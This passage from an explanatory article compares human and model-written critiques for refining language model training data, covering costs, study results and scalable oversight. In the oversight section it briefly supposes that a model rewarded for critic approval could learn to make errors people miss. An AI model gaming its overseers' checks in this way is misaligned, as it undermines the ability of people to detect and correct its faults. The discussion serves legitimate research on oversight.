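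For coding work, the same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* gave a median of $60, slightly more than Chen and colleagues paid. Rates for similar work vary widely between platforms. In law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24. These are advertised rates, so workers may earn less. Developers usually pay the platform a fee on top.

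If the same expert writes both critiques and repairs, the hourly rate cancels out of the inequality, so the choice between them depends only on time and yield. But a higher rate makes every wasted annotation more expensive. A 27-minute annotation costs about $27 at $60 an hour and $180 at a lawyer's rate of $400. With a 61% yield, the lawyer's work costs almost $300 per usable example.

### Cheap examples can be poor value

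Cheaper examples don't always buy more improvement. In the code study, the benchmark's own solutions cost nothing but did not improve first-try success. The 172 annotations behind the refinements cost about $3,960 and raised it by ten points, or roughly $400 per point. The 78 human repairs cost about $1,790 and raised it by seven points, or roughly $260 per point. With only 100 test tasks, the gains are too uncertain to say which was the better value. Both totals also include work the method did not need.

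Improving summaries took much more human time. Training on 5,000 refinements gave a win rate four points higher than training on 5,000 uncorrected drafts. At about three minutes per critique, each point took more than 60 hours of critics' time. With 100 examples, the critiques gave no advantage, so a small pilot would have missed the benefit.

The value of a correction also depends on how good the draft already is. In Ling and colleagues' study, refinement raised the ratings of the weakest answers by up to four points out of ten, while answers that had scored 9 or 10 fell by an average of 2.2. Part of this contrast is a statistical artefact, because an original that happened to get generous ratings would tend to score lower after refinement even if its quality hadn't changed. But some of the decline is probably real, since Ling and colleagues also saw unnecessary restructuring dilute specific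 answers. Scheurer and colleagues had found the same problem in their 2022 experiment when a model revised summaries that were already good. Leaving good drafts alone saves the price of annotation and may avoid making them worse.

### Models that criticise and edit

A model can write thousands of critiques for what a lawyer charges for an afternoon, so researchers have been trying to replace human critics with models since at least 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to find faults in summaries. The models learned from human critiques, so people still had to write the training examples. People rated the models' critiques as clearly less helpful than human ones.

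The models could also use their own critiques to revise their summaries, but only the largest ones benefited. Even then, a critique beat a plain request for a better version only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Using the extra computation to generate several revisions without critiques and choose among them seemed to work better still.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from the same year, used a model instead of people to correct individual answers about harmful requests. The model criticised and revised its own answers using a list of principles written by people, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. When Chen and colleagues replaced their human critics with a 2022 OpenAI model, the code-writing model they trained did worse, although the comparison was uneven.

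By 2024, a model could write both the critiques and the rewrites for general questions. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo criticised and rewrote the answers of a weaker open model. The weaker model learned to criticise and revise its own answers, then trained further on the results. The 70-billion-parameter version's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.6% to 25.8%. Much of this gain may come from imitating a far stronger model. The benchmark also uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, which could favour answers that sound like GPT-4.

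Cohere's translation model shows how far a developer can now go without human editors. To make preference pairs, Kocmi and colleagues used this procedure:

1. The model in training drafts a translation.
2. A judge model marks the errors, and the system discards the draft if there are none.
3. Another model corrects the marked errors.
4. The judge checks the new version, and the last two steps repeat until no major error remains or the tenth round ends.

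The draft and its corrected version then form a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). For a separate dataset, used to train the model to correct translations, the researchers kept an edit only if a judge model scored it above the draft. They used models instead of people partly because human edits of translations are scarce and hard to collect in large numbers.

The DPO stage raised translation quality from 76.2 to 80.1 on the researchers' scale. A language model assigned the scores using the same method the researchers had used to filter training data, so some of the gain may reflect the scoring model's biases. They checked the method against human annotations of 24,000 translated segments. Its ranking of two translations matched the human ranking 51% of the time, compared with 45% for an established automatic measure. Ties make agreement harder than in a two-way choice, but the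 method still disagrees with people too often to be the only check on quality.

A later stage of reinforcement learning made the model worse at some less widely used languages, which the researchers attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. People no longer corrected the translations, but human evaluators still found problems with tone, formality and idioms that the automatic system had missed, and the team built new training data to fix them.

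Human labels were not always the better option. A model trained only on human labels to detect translation errors barely improved on the baseline. The researchers suspect the annotators were inconsistent, and used a judge model's labels instead.

### Recent comparisons of human and model critics

Ling and colleagues ran the most direct recent test. They had a model write two revisions of each answer. For one, it followed the experts' written critiques. For the other, it was given only the experts' vote for the better answer and had to infer what to improve.

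| Version | Average rating out of 10 | Queries on which it was rated best |
|---|---|---|
| Original favourite | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised from written critiques | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were rated higher than the original, and the difference between them was far too small to be meaningful. The written critiques added little to the average rating, perhaps because many of them contained little detail. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or had five words or fewer. A careful critic might have done better but would also have cost more.

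Revisions based on critiques were better organised and had more relevant detail, while those based on votes were better at cutting unnecessary text. One vote-based revision reduced a rambling 1,643-word answer to 478 words. The study didn't include revisions the model made without expert input, so it can't show that the votes were necessary.

Research papers are a harder test because a good reviewer has to judge which weaknesses matter. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared human and model reviews and found that people more often identified higher-order weaknesses and made clear what the authors should revise first, while the models structured their arguments more explicitly. Asking a model to write like an expert can make a critique sound more authoritative without improving the judgement behind it. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) found a model's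 critiques consistent but "hardly insightful", and human judges scored them lower than the model's abstracts.

In *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), model critiques improved tables of research papers less than "oracle" critiques, which stand in for those of an ideal critic. To find out why, one of the researchers read 25 of the model's critiques. Six were too generic to help, five contained reasoning that proved unsound on close inspection, and five had factual errors. A developer could filter out generic comments easily, but finding bad reasoning takes nearly as much expertise as writing the critique.

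Training a critic to write critiques that look good may not solve this. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewarded critiques for how much they improved the revised answer. A critic trained on another model's preferences between critiques wrote more thorough analyses, but it often gave vague suggestions and sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

These tests mostly used models weaker than current ones, and none trained the same model on human and machine critiques of the same drafts. They are therefore better evidence of what kinds of fault a model critic misses than of how large the gap between human and model critics is now.

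### Is criticism easier than demonstration?

Critiques also matter because models may soon do tasks that their supervisors can't do well, and then nobody can write the ideal answer for them to copy. Researchers call the supervision of such models scalable oversight. Chen and colleagues present their method as a weak form of it, because a person can improve the model by judging its answers even if they can't write better ones.

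The argument works only if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. In one of their test tasks, a logic puzzle, the solver must find true and false values that satisfy every clause in a list. The search can be long. But to show that a proposed solution is wrong, a critic only has to name one clause it violates, which anyone can check in seconds.

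A fault is easy to check once someone has pointed it out, but in most writing, finding it may be as hard as writing a good answer. For example, to know that a summary of a long report omits nothing important, a critic has to read the report, which is most of the work of summarising it.

People can't criticise faults they don't notice. To measure how often people miss faults, Saunders and colleagues asked writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. Other people looked for as many faults as they could, with no time limit, and found the hidden flaw only 27% of the time. If a developer trained a model on refinements based on those critiques, most of the hidden flaws would remain in the training data. If a developer rewarded the model for whatever the critics approved of, it could learn to make mistakes that people don't notice.

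This does not make demonstrations safer in general, because someone who overlooks an error in a summary might well make the same error when writing one. The important question is whether someone who could not have produced a good result can still recognize a bad one. A customer who can't program can see that the total on a bill is wrong, but it may take a specialist to notice an unsafe drug combination in a medical note. Even when the failure is obvious, a critic who can't locate its cause gives the model little to learn from.

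### Helping people find the faults

A model can also suggest faults for a person to accept or reject. This relies on the strongest part of the argument, that checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching the whole text. Saunders and colleagues tested this approach by showing half of their reviewers up to eight model-written critiques of each summary.

| | Without help | With model critiques |
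|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged which critiques were valid. The share judged valid hardly changed when the model helped, so the reviewers apparently did not just accept whatever it suggested. With help, they wrote more valid critiques and took only slightly longer, so the time spent on each valid critique fell by up to about a third. That estimate excludes the time people spent writing the critiques used to train the model.

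Even with help, reviewers missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, and the additional faults they found were mostly minor. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they improved even faster at criticising them. The models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. When a model can't explain a flaw, reviewers have no complaint to check.
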